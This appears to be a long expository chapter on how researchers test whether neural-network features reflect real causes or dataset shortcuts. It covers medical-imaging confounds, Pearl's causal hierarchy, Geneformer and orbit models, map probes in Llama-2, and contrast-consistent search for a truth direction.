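Cropping fails because the lungs themselves carry signs of the source. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to recognise which of four large collections an X-ray came from. With everything except the heart and lungs blacked out, the best network was right about 99% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It was right about 89% of the time when it had only the outlines of organs and bones. Outlines contain no scanner noise, so Dack and Dai suspect that they reflect differences between the patients, such as age. (Another network had drawn the outlines, and it may have made different errors on each collection.)

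### Recognising the chemist

*Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) describes a more recent case, from drug discovery. Blevins and Quigley used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects on proteins, to train a model to predict from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. An actual author was among the model's top five predictions 60% of the time. They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein, using only the first model's author probabilities and the identity of the protein. Its AUROC was 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model that received the structure itself. Laboratories tend to work on the same proteins and kinds of molecule repeatedly, so a model that recognises the laboratory can predict the result fairly well.

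This comparison slightly overstates the case. The author probabilities are computed from the molecule's structure and preserve much of it, since simple probes could recover individual structural details from them with a median AUROC of about 0.9. The second model could therefore have used some real chemistry. A model given only the authors' actual names would better measure how much the source alone predicts. Still, anyone who finds a "binding" feature in a model trained on this database should check whether it marks a laboratory's style.

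### A testosterone predictor that predicted sex

A shortcut can also come from the people in the data rather than from how the data were collected. In *Age and Sex Affect Deep Learning Prediction of Cardiometabolic Risk Factors from Retinal Images* (2020), Gerrits, Elen and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar. The networks predicted testosterone with an average error of 3.76 nmol/L, which seemed acceptable. But men have far more testosterone than women, and a network could identify a person's sex from the same photographs with an AUROC of 0.97. When Gerrits and colleagues analysed men and women separately, the apparent ability to predict testosterone largely disappeared, and they concluded that the network had been predicting sex.

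As with the two satellites, a difference between groups can account for most of the variance. Suppose men average 16 nmol/L with a standard deviation of 5, women average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sample has equal numbers of each. A network that outputs 16 for every man and 1 for every woman then explains 82% of the total variance, but none of the variance within either group.

Tumour images raise the same problem. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that infer molecular markers of cancer from pictures of tissue. The networks' accuracy for one marker varied substantially with the status of other markers that often occur with it. For several markers, the networks did only modestly better than a pathologist could using routine observations such as the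 tumour's grade. Testing within subgroups can also strengthen a finding. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) found that predictions of gene mutations stayed largely accurate within subgroups of breast tumours, so the subtype could not account for most of the model's success.

### Patterns that predict well and mean nothing to people

Sex and laterality markers are easy to understand once someone has found them. Networks also use patterns that people can't perceive, and researchers disagree about whether these count as knowledge. The dispute grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer.

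Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such alterations exploit real regularities in the data. They call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label *y*, and non-robust if a tiny, well-chosen change to the picture can destroy that correlation. In their main experiment, they:

1. altered a picture of, say, a dog imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat;
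2. labelled the altered picture "cat", and did the same for a whole dataset with randomly chosen wrong labels;
3. trained a new network on these pictures, which to a person all look mislabelled;
4. tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

The new network classified about 63% of images correctly on a dataset with ten categories. It could only have learned to recognize cats from the invisible alterations, so ordinary pictures of cats must contain similar patterns.

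Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that these patterns are not noise but denies that they must therefore be signal. They could be artifacts, which can also be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph tells the viewer where the sun was, yet there was no flare in the scene. For Buckner, an artifact comes from the way a system processes its input, so a network can contain one even if the researcher reads the network perfectly. (A method artifact, by contrast, comes from the reading.)

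Buckner argues against discarding every pattern that people can't perceive. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and networks that predict protein folding may likewise detect real patterns too complex for a person to grasp. Telling such patterns from artifacts would require a theory of which network designs produce which artifacts. Buckner also suggests checking whether a feature recurs under very different methods, and whether acting on it changes anything in the world.

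In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues ran a check of the first kind. They made datasets that contained only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which use no labels. On small photographs in ten categories, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the performance achieved with ordinary pictures under every method, but networks trained on non-robust features kept as little as 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That seems too strong, since a pattern can be present in the pictures even if some training methods fail to pick it up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives Buckner's suspicion more support. It attributes adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, in which a network represents more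 features than its activations have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

Ilyas and colleagues are persuasive about the data, but their experiment can't show whether a pattern is true of the world. They tested their networks on pictures from the same collection, so a feature that came from how people photographed cats would still count as useful. Buckner is right that prediction alone is not enough, but it is hard to look for artifacts without the theory that Buckner calls for. For now, researchers who find a feature they can't interpret can at least check whether it comes from a known kind of flaw in data.

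### Searching for a shortcut

The search has four steps:

1. Write down how each label and measurement came about, including who made it, where, when and with which instrument.
2. Test whether the feature predicts the site, batch, instrument or date, and whether these alone predict the outcome.
3. Compare cases that match on the suspected variable, or analyse each group separately.
4. Remove the suspected cue from the inputs and test again.

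The first step can reveal a flaw before anyone runs a computation. Ben Ahmed and colleagues point out that some COVID-19 studies took their comparison images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could have separated the groups by rib cage size. But a list can include only what someone recorded. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) wanted to keep all X-rays from the same doctor together when they divided their data, but they had no information about the source of some images.

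For the second step, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, offer a measure that covers a model's activations as a whole. They took tissue images of five cancer types from five medical centres and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in the activations. They then computed

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

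Only one of ten models scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its activations with 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. The index should be compared with its chance level. With two equally common cancer types and ten equally common centres, randomly chosen neighbours would share the type half the time and the centre a tenth of the time, so the index, which is the ratio of the two, would be 5 even if the activations contained no biological information.

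A feature that predicts which satellite took an image may still be genuine. If valley soil really is wetter, a true moisture feature will also differ between the two satellites. The test can also miss a shortcut if the recorded categories are too coarse, for example if one satellite's software changed halfway through the season.

Matching or stratifying can separate these possibilities, because a moisture feature should still predict yield among fields photographed with the same camera. When researchers suspect many variables, they often adjust for them statistically instead. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to extract features from models of abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and found 4,463 associations with later disease. Only 1,198 of these (27%) remained after each was adjusted for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol, smoking and ten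 related features. A feature for ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, lost 54 of its 68 associations, which makes sense if the fluid is mostly a sign of other illness. Another feature, which nobody has fully identified, kept 52 of 96. It also remained predictive when patients were stratified by cirrhosis, gallbladder removal and other liver-related conditions.

The results depended on the cut-off for choosing which features to adjust for, and adjusting for the wrong variable can remove a real effect. Stratifying also requires groups that overlap. If every COVID-19 image comes from one collection and every other image comes from another, only new data can separate the effects of the disease from the effects of the collection.

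In the fourth step, a drop in performance shows that the cue mattered, but if performance holds steady, the network may have switched to another cue. It therefore also helps to remove the part of the image that should matter. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs, and a network could still tell any two collections apart with an AUROC of at least 0.92. This test works less well when the cue lies inside the region of interest. *Mask of truth* (2024) found strong evidence of shortcuts by masking chest X-rays, but the same analysis showed no sign of them in images used to detect glaucoma, where they may be better hidden. Removing a cue completely is also difficult. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes work by Kömen and colleagues in which performance still dropped from one medical centre to another, even after they standardised the colours of stained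 tissue and corrected the activations for differences between centres.

All four steps can miss a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose irrigated farms tend to own newer harvesters, whose meters overstate the yield by 5%. If no one noted the meter model, irrigated fields will seem to yield more than they do in every region and under every camera. Unrecorded differences in how clinics handle blood samples could mislead a search for signs of Alzheimer's disease in the same way. The researcher could discover the faulty meters by weighing some of the grain, but further analysis of the original ten thousand records probably would not reveal them.

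## Deciding whether an association is a cause

Suppose the search for shortcuts finds none, and wetter fields yield more in every region and with every camera. A farmer considering buying irrigation equipment still doesn't know whether watering a field would raise its yield, because wet fields may yield more for some other reason.

### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts such questions into three levels. They apply to a network as well as to a farm:

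| Level | Formula | About farmland | About the crop network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(*y* given *x*) | Do wetter fields yield more? | Are predictions higher when the moisture feature is strong? |
| Intervention | P(*y* given do(*x*)) | Would yields rise if someone watered the fields? | Would predictions rise if someone strengthened the feature? |
| Counterfactual | P(*yₓ* given *x′*, *y′*) | Would this dry field, which had a poor harvest, have done better with more water? | Would the prediction for this picture have been higher with a stronger feature? |

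The expression do(*x*) means that someone sets the moisture to *x*, whereas *x* alone means that the field happened to have that moisture. The third formula gives the chance that the harvest would have been *y* under moisture *x*, when in fact the moisture was *x′* and the harvest *y′*.

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Its sales records aren't enough to answer this, because customers may not react as they did when the price rose for other reasons. Counterfactual questions are harder still, because nobody can rerun last year with the field watered.

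The answers at the two levels can even be opposite. In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) simulate people who take aspirin for headaches. Aspirin shortens a headache, but people with worse headaches take more of it, so those who take the most have the longest headaches. A network that saw only doses and durations would correctly learn to predict a longer headache from a larger dose. Someone who concluded from this that aspirin prolongs headaches would be wrong, and might avoid a drug that works.

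### Two worlds with the same records

A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here are two graphs for the crop data, with invented numbers:

- **Water world (moisture → yield).** Half the fields are wet. Of the wet fields, 80% have a good harvest, and of the dry ones 20%.
- **Soil world (moisture ← soil → yield).** Half the fields have deep soil, which holds water and also feeds the crop. Of these, 90% are wet and 87.5% have a good harvest. For shallow soil the figures are 10% and 12.5%. Among fields with the same soil, moisture makes no difference.

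In the soil world, the share of fields that are wet and have a good harvest is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.40. In the water world it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The other three combinations also match:

| Both worlds | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 40% | 10% |
| Dry | 10% | 40% |

Suppose that moisture causes good harvests in a "water world", while in a "soil world" good soil causes both moisture and good harvests, and moisture itself has no effect. In either world, a perfectly trained network with data on moisture but not soil will give wet fields an 80% chance of a good harvest and dry fields 20%. But if someone irrigates every field, 80% will have a good harvest in the water world and only 50% in the soil world. A million more records of moisture and harvests would make the network's estimates more precise, but they wouldn't show which world the records came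 from.

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied models that use a separate neural network for each variable and can represent any causal system whose variables have finitely many values. They proved that for almost every such system, there is a model that matches all the observational data perfectly but gives wrong answers about interventions. A trained network may answer them correctly, but we can't tell that from its fit to the data.

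Observational data can rule out some causal graphs. If the researcher measures soil depth and finds that wet and dry fields with the same soil do equally well, that rules out the graph in which water improves the crop. Other graphs will remain because they imply the same pattern of dependence. *Comprehensive Review and Empirical Evaluation of Causal Discovery Algorithms for Numerical Data* (2024) gives the example of a chain in which *P* causes *Q* and *Q* causes *R*, which implies the same dependences as the reversed chain, in which *R* causes *Q* and *Q* causes *P*.

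### Why experiments on the network don't help

Both worlds would produce the same predictor, so an experiment on it must have the same result in both. Suppose the researcher strengthens the moisture feature for a dry field and the predicted chance of a good harvest rises from 20% to 80%. Irrigating the field would raise its actual chance to 80% in the water world but leave it at 20% in the soil world.

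The experiment reveals a cause inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* places ablation on Pearl's second level, intervention, only as evidence of how an edit changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. As evidence about farmland, the result stays on the first level, association, because the network learned from data on fields that nobody had manipulated.

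### Gene regulation in two single-cell models

Cell biology is a good place to test whether features capture causes, because laboratories have silenced thousands of genes one at a time and recorded the effects. Kendiukhov used such data in a 2026 atlas of features from Geneformer and scGPT, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*.

The atlas contains over 107,000 SAE features. Of Geneformer's features, 52.4% matched known biology in gene databases, and of scGPT's, 31.0%. To find out whether Geneformer used its features, Kendiukhov took 50 with a database match from one layer, set each to zero in 200 cells and computed

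specificity = (average change in the output for the feature's own genes) / (average change for other genes)

ignoring the sign of the changes. The median was 2.36, so a typical feature mattered more than twice as much for its own genes as for others. By the standards of the earlier checks, these are respectable features.

The next test concerned transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. It used CRISPRi, a technique that silences a chosen gene in living cells:

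1. Take 20 cells in which CRISPRi has silenced a particular transcription factor.
2. Run their gene activity through Geneformer and find the features that respond differently than in untreated cells.
3. Check whether the top genes of those features include more of the factor's known targets than chance would explain. The known targets come from a database called TRRUST.

Only 3 of 48 transcription factors passed, or 5 with a control that used several tissues. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect two or three of the 48 to pass by chance.

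The problem may lie in the models, which learned mostly from cells that nobody had manipulated. A model can predict one gene's activity from another's if the two rise and fall together. As with moisture and yield, this correlation doesn't show which gene controls the other, or whether a third controls both.

The SAEs could also be at fault, since they may miss rare features or split one regulatory relationship across many features. But Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, also got discouraging results without SAEs, using Geneformer's attention scores to predict which genes would change when CRISPRi silenced another gene. The AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.703 for ordinary correlations between genes. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies, regardless of which gene was silenced, gave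 0.881. In a second cell type, attention scored higher than correlation (0.748 to 0.658), but variance was again highest at 0.866.

A model could also fail this test despite representing regulation correctly. TRRUST lists only a fraction of true regulatory relationships, and a factor that controls a gene in one tissue may not do so in another. Twenty cells is a small sample for such noisy measurements.

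The models seem the most likely cause of the failure, because their training did little to reward distinguishing regulation from co-activity. But the result of 3 out of 48 can't establish this without a further control, which is to run the enrichment test on the raw gene activity of the same 20 cells. That data already contains the effects of the silencing. If the genes that changed are not enriched for TRRUST targets either, even a perfect model would probably have failed. If they are enriched, the next step would be to train a probe on Geneformer's activations. If the probe found the targets that the SAE missed, the SAE would be the more likely cause.

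### Orbits without gravity

With planets we know the true law, so there is no incomplete database to worry about. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, using what they call an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another. The probe works as follows:

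1. Choose new tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, here the masses, positions and velocities.
2. Train copies of the network a little further on a few examples of each task.
3. See how the copies extrapolate. If the network organises its inputs by their true state, the copies should give the same answer for two histories that end in the same state, and should be able to give different answers when the states differ.

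Unlike an ordinary probe, which tests what one can read from the activations now, this one tests what the network readily learns next. The orbit network did badly on this test. Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, then searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found formulas that differed from Newton's law, made no physical sense, and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

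*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) got a different result by changing three design choices. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as predicting coordinates as continuous numbers, adding noise to the past positions, and restricting how far back the network can look. Continuous coordinates alone did not produce Newtonian forces. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions, much as Johannes Kepler described the planets before Newton. The network computed gravitational forces internally only when Liu and colleagues cut the history to two positions.

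A little mechanics explains why two positions make the difference. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a* · Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line. The only unknown is the acceleration *a*, the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. A network given fifty positions can fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it, but a network given only two has to compute something equivalent to *a*.

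The Newtonian and Keplerian networks both predict undisturbed orbits well, but they differ under an intervention that ordinary orbits never contain, such as a collision that knocks a planet onto a new course. Two positions after the collision, the Newtonian network has the data it needs to predict the planet's motion, while the Keplerian network is still fitting an ellipse to a mixture of old and new positions.

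This result is encouraging for finding laws in networks, but Liu and colleagues could see why two positions was the right number because they already knew Newton's mechanics. Someone studying an unknown system would have to try different numbers of positions, and might find several "laws" that all predicted well.

Christou and colleagues also tested how readily orbit models learn forces. They trained each model for 1,000 more steps with 25 labelled forces per orbit, then scored its predicted force directions against the true ones, with 1 being perfect and 0 meaning no relation. A plain model averaged 0.34. A model that used positions relative to the star, and had an extra training objective about how its activations change over time, averaged 0.54. The gap is uncertain because each model was pretrained only once. In a separate forecasting test, the model with the smallest position error was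 worse at conserving angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, than a model with over three times the position error.

### When a causal model is unavoidable

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also gives a mathematical reason for optimism. It proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that better decisions require a more accurate model.

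Suppose a program advises farmers whether to rent extra storage, which pays only if more than 65% of fields will have a good harvest. Someone tells the program that a share *q* of all fields, picked at random, will be kept wet and the rest kept dry. In the water world, the share of good harvests is then 0.2 + 0.6*q*, so the right advice changes at *q* = 0.75. In the soil world, the share is 50% whatever *q* is, so renting is never right. A program that advises well for every *q* must therefore distinguish the two worlds, and we can learn the effect of water by watching where its advice changes. The general proof also uses mixtures of interventions to find where the agent switches decisions.

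The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The agent receives a description of each change.
- The changes include interventions on all the variables that matter to the outcome, and mixtures of such interventions.
- The agent's decision doesn't itself affect those variables, as renting storage doesn't affect the harvest.
- No single decision is best under every change.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible under all of them.

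The crop network has passed no such test. It predicts well for fields that nobody manipulated, but that isn't enough for the theorem to apply. Checking the last assumption would also require knowing what happens under the interventions, which is what the farmer wanted to find out. The theorem is more useful for a system with a long record of success in changing conditions. That record is evidence that the system contains causal knowledge somewhere, though an SAE or a probe may still fail to find it.

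Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. From such an agent's choices alone, one can recover the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in its goals, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate can fall short of the best possible. If *P* = 0.5, *n* = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11. The proof assumes that the agent observes its environment fully, that the environment's rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment.

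The recovered probabilities describe what the agent's own actions do, but they don't show how the other variables affect each other. Richens and colleagues point out that when two variables change together, an agent can plan perfectly without any information on which causes the other. They also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it must reach in a single step.

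A second reason for hope is that training data often contain the results of experiments. A network that only reads records can still learn from interventions that someone else made. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent to imitate an expert who changed each of five variables in turn, watched the effects and then used them to reach a goal. The fourth variable never influenced the fifth in the training examples, but it did in the test. The agent discovered this by experimenting and came close to the best possible score. It had learned from the records how to find causes, but it still had to run its own experiments to find the new one.

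In the crop case, suppose a tenth of the records came from trials that irrigated fields at random, and the network's inputs identified those records. Of the fields irrigated in the trials, 80% would have a good harvest in the water world and 50% in the soil world. The best predictor would then differ between the two worlds, and the researcher could learn something about causes from a feature read from it. So it is worth finding out whether a dataset includes any interventions, and whether the network had the information to recognise them.

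### What licenses a causal reading

If the researcher has measured every common cause of moisture and yield, it is possible to estimate the effect of watering without an experiment. Pearl gives the formula, where *z* is the common cause:

P(*y* given do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* given *x*, *z*) · P(*z*)

In the soil world, we take the share of good harvests among wet fields of each soil type and weight it by how common that soil is in the whole country. This gives 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 50%, the share of good harvests that irrigation would produce. Looking only at wet fields gives 80%, because most of them have deep soil. The formula fails if there is another common cause, such as a farmer's skill, and Pearl notes that in this graph the data cannot show whether one exists.

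Another approach is to assume something about the mathematical form of the relationships. According to *Causal Structure Learning* (2022), some of these assumptions allow observational data to distinguish graphs that would otherwise look the same. It doesn't help to assume only that the variables are discrete, like wet and dry here, or that they follow a normal distribution.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that ordinary probability can handle all of this without Pearl's notation, if one writes down how the world with the intervention relates to the world in the records. For aspirin, they assume that the body responds to a given dose in the same way whether the patient chose it or someone else assigned it. Their disagreement with Pearl is about language, and both sides accept that the causal conclusion depends on assumptions beyond the observed data.

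| What the researcher has | What it supports | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised experiment | The effect of watering on the plots tested | To extend it to other farms, water must work the same way there |
| Records of past irrigation | The effect of that irrigation | The records show which fields it reached, and the choice was random or depended only on recorded facts |
| Measurements of common causes | An adjusted estimate of the effect | No common cause is missing, and each group contains both wet and dry fields |
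| Moisture readings from before the harvest | The harvest did not cause the moisture | Nothing more, but a common cause remains possible |
| An assumed mathematical form | In some cases, the direction of the arrows | The form is correct and of a kind that separates the graphs |
| Only the network and its original records | "Wetter fields yield more" | The association is not a shortcut |

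## Deciding whether a text-trained model reflects the world or what people write about it

Unlike the crop network, which learned from photographs and harvest records, a language model trained on farming manuals, magazines and forums learns only from what people chose to write. A feature that seems to mark practices that raise yields may instead mark practices that writers recommend. The two are hard to tell apart because writers usually recommend practices that do raise yields. Researchers have studied this problem most closely with geography, where anyone can look up the right answer.

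### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people and works through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They recorded the activations at the end of each name and fitted linear probes to predict the place's coordinates or the date of the person or work. The fitting procedure minimised

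‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one name, *Y* holds the true coordinates or dates, and *W* holds the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights because they would help the probe memorise individual names.

On names held back for testing, the probes for the largest model explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, 84% in historical figures' years of death, and 36% in the coordinates of places in New York City. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that such models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", though they say a map and a timeline are not yet a model of how the world changes.

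They also described how a probe could do well even if the model had no map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country. A probe can multiply the "France" feature by the latitude of central France, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. This puts each place in the middle of its country. The model would then represent only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from the researcher's labels.

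To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate that country's places. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error averaged 0.07 when the country was included in training and 0.16 when it was left out. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, because features for larger regions could produce the same result. Similarity between neighbouring countries could also produce it. If the activations for Portuguese places resemble those for Spanish ones, a probe trained without Portugal will still put Lisbon near Spain. Leaving out a whole continent is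 a stricter test because it removes most of the neighbours.

### The same map from word counts

A static word vector is a list of numbers for a word, which a simple program learns from the words that tend to appear near it. The list is the same in every sentence, and no later layers process it. Researchers had found geographic information in such vectors well before Llama-2. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* found that several small language models predicted city coordinates no better than static vectors did. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that such studies used only small models and a few hundred cities, but they didn't try static vectors on their own data.

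Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran that comparison. The table gives the share of variance that probes explained for the same names:

| | Coordinates of places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Word statistics alone give between half and three quarters of the language model's performance. The language model does much better, but mostly by sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Within continents, predicted and true latitudes had a correlation of 0.80 for Llama-2 and 0.33 for GloVe, a widely used set of static word vectors. Giving every place the average latitude of its country would yield a correlation of 0.92, so imperfect knowledge of which country each place is in would be enough to produce Llama-2's result. Within countries, where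 that knowledge doesn't help, the correlations were 0.36 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for static vectors, so the probes explained only about 13% and 6% of the variance.

Barenholtz also tried vectors for Wikipedia entities, which represent the state of Washington and George Washington separately, while ordinary static vectors use one vector for both. The entity vectors closed most of the gap with Llama-2, although they too come from word statistics. This suggests that much of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying which thing a name refers to.

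The comparison tests what a probe can read from the activations, but not how the model uses them. Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that the model does use them. In the smallest Llama-2, the activation of one neuron correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books at 0.77. When they fixed this neuron at different values while the model completed sentences such as "… was written in 19", the most likely decade changed. But a model that dates songs by association with other words could react in the same way, so this is evidence of a date feature rather than of a timeline.

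The model's behaviour could provide better evidence. Someone could tell the model that an invented town lies 100 km north of Lyon, then ask whether the town is closer to Dijon or Marseille. No training text mentions the town, so the model would have to combine the new information with what it has learned about the other cities. If it succeeded on many varied questions like this, word associations would be a less plausible explanation for its answers.

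### Why writing has a shape

Word counts can produce a map because people tend to mention things together when they are close in space or time. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, so May and June appear together as often as October and November. They proved that this regularity determines the shape that the vectors form in word-vector models.

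A small case with the four seasons shows why. Suppose that, after allowing for how common each word is, the association between two seasons is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Training a word-vector model roughly means finding vectors whose dot products match these numbers. The following vectors match them exactly:

- winter (1, 0)
- spring (0, 1)
- summer (−1, 0)
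- autumn (0, −1)

For example, winter·spring = 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, and winter·summer = 1×(−1) + 0×0 = −1. The four points lie on a circle in the order of the year, even though the program had only a table of associations. The same reasoning puts the twelve months on a circle and historical years along a smooth curve. It also explains how a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from the vectors for cities. Karkada and colleagues found that their predictions matched both large language models and simpler word-vector models.

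They then removed every sentence that mentions two months together, to test whether the circle depended on those sentences. It largely survived. They attribute this to a hidden variable, here the time of year, that influences many words at once. December and January both appear near "snow", and June and July near "beach", so a model can recover the order of the months from sentences that mention only one month.

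*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted flexible curves to Llama-2's activations for almost 30,000 songs, films and books and found one that follows their release dates. The theory predicts this kind of shape for dates, so finding a curve instead of a straight line doesn't show that a model has gone beyond word statistics.

### Right without a map

The debate about world models matters more for understanding the model than for learning facts about the world. Word statistics contain real geographic information because the people who write about places also live in them and travel between them. A probe that reads this information can be right even if the model contains nothing like a map, just as tree rings record past rainfall although a tree has no model of the weather.

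But a tree ring can also be narrow because insects ate the leaves that year, and someone who infers a dry year from it will be wrong. Text misleads similarly when something other than the facts determines what people write.

Fame is one such influence. English-language writers probably mention London with New York far more often than with Minsk, although New York is about three times as far away. Placing cities by how often people mention them together would put London too close to New York. For the same reason, important cities within a country may seem closer to each other than they are.

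Writers also prefer to report what is unusual. A farming newspaper covers the flood that ruined a harvest and ignores the fields where nothing happened, so a model trained on it could overestimate how often floods ruin harvests. Text can also reflect how people feel about a thing more closely than what the thing does. Barenholtz cites earlier work that recovered people's ratings of danger from static vectors, using directions between words with opposite meanings. People may rate sharks as more dangerous than cows even in countries where cows kill more people.

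Many people believe and repeat things that are false. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) cites the myths that people are either left-brained or right-brained and that handwriting reveals personality. The language models it tested accepted such myths less readily than people do. A model trained on human writing therefore doesn't necessarily adopt the average person's beliefs, perhaps because the training data also includes psychologists' corrections.

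### Looking for a direction that means "true"

If a language model's activations marked true statements differently from false ones, whatever people believed, a researcher could use that mark to separate facts from misconceptions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

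1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions from the first and the average over all the "No" versions from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p⁺* for "Yes" and *p⁻* for "No", by minimising

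loss = [*p⁺* − (1 − *p⁻*)]² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term is small when at least one of them is close to 0. This prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. With *p⁺* = 0.9 and *p⁻* = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. In one model, putting examples of wrong answers before the question reduced the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained above 80%. The probe seemed able to read knowledge stored in the model even when the model's answers were false.

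Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can be as low for other properties as it is for knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can set *p⁺* to 1 and *p⁻* to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value. The property CCS finds must therefore depend on which one is most prominent in the activations.

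Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Many probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS) detected the added word perfectly but identified positive reviews no better than chance. In a more realistic test, they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In a third test, Alice gave no opinion on the question at hand, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted the wrong answers she would give about companies.

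Farquhar and colleagues argue that adding more consistency rules is unlikely to solve the problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from features for what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so a method that searches for consistency may find one of them instead of the truth.

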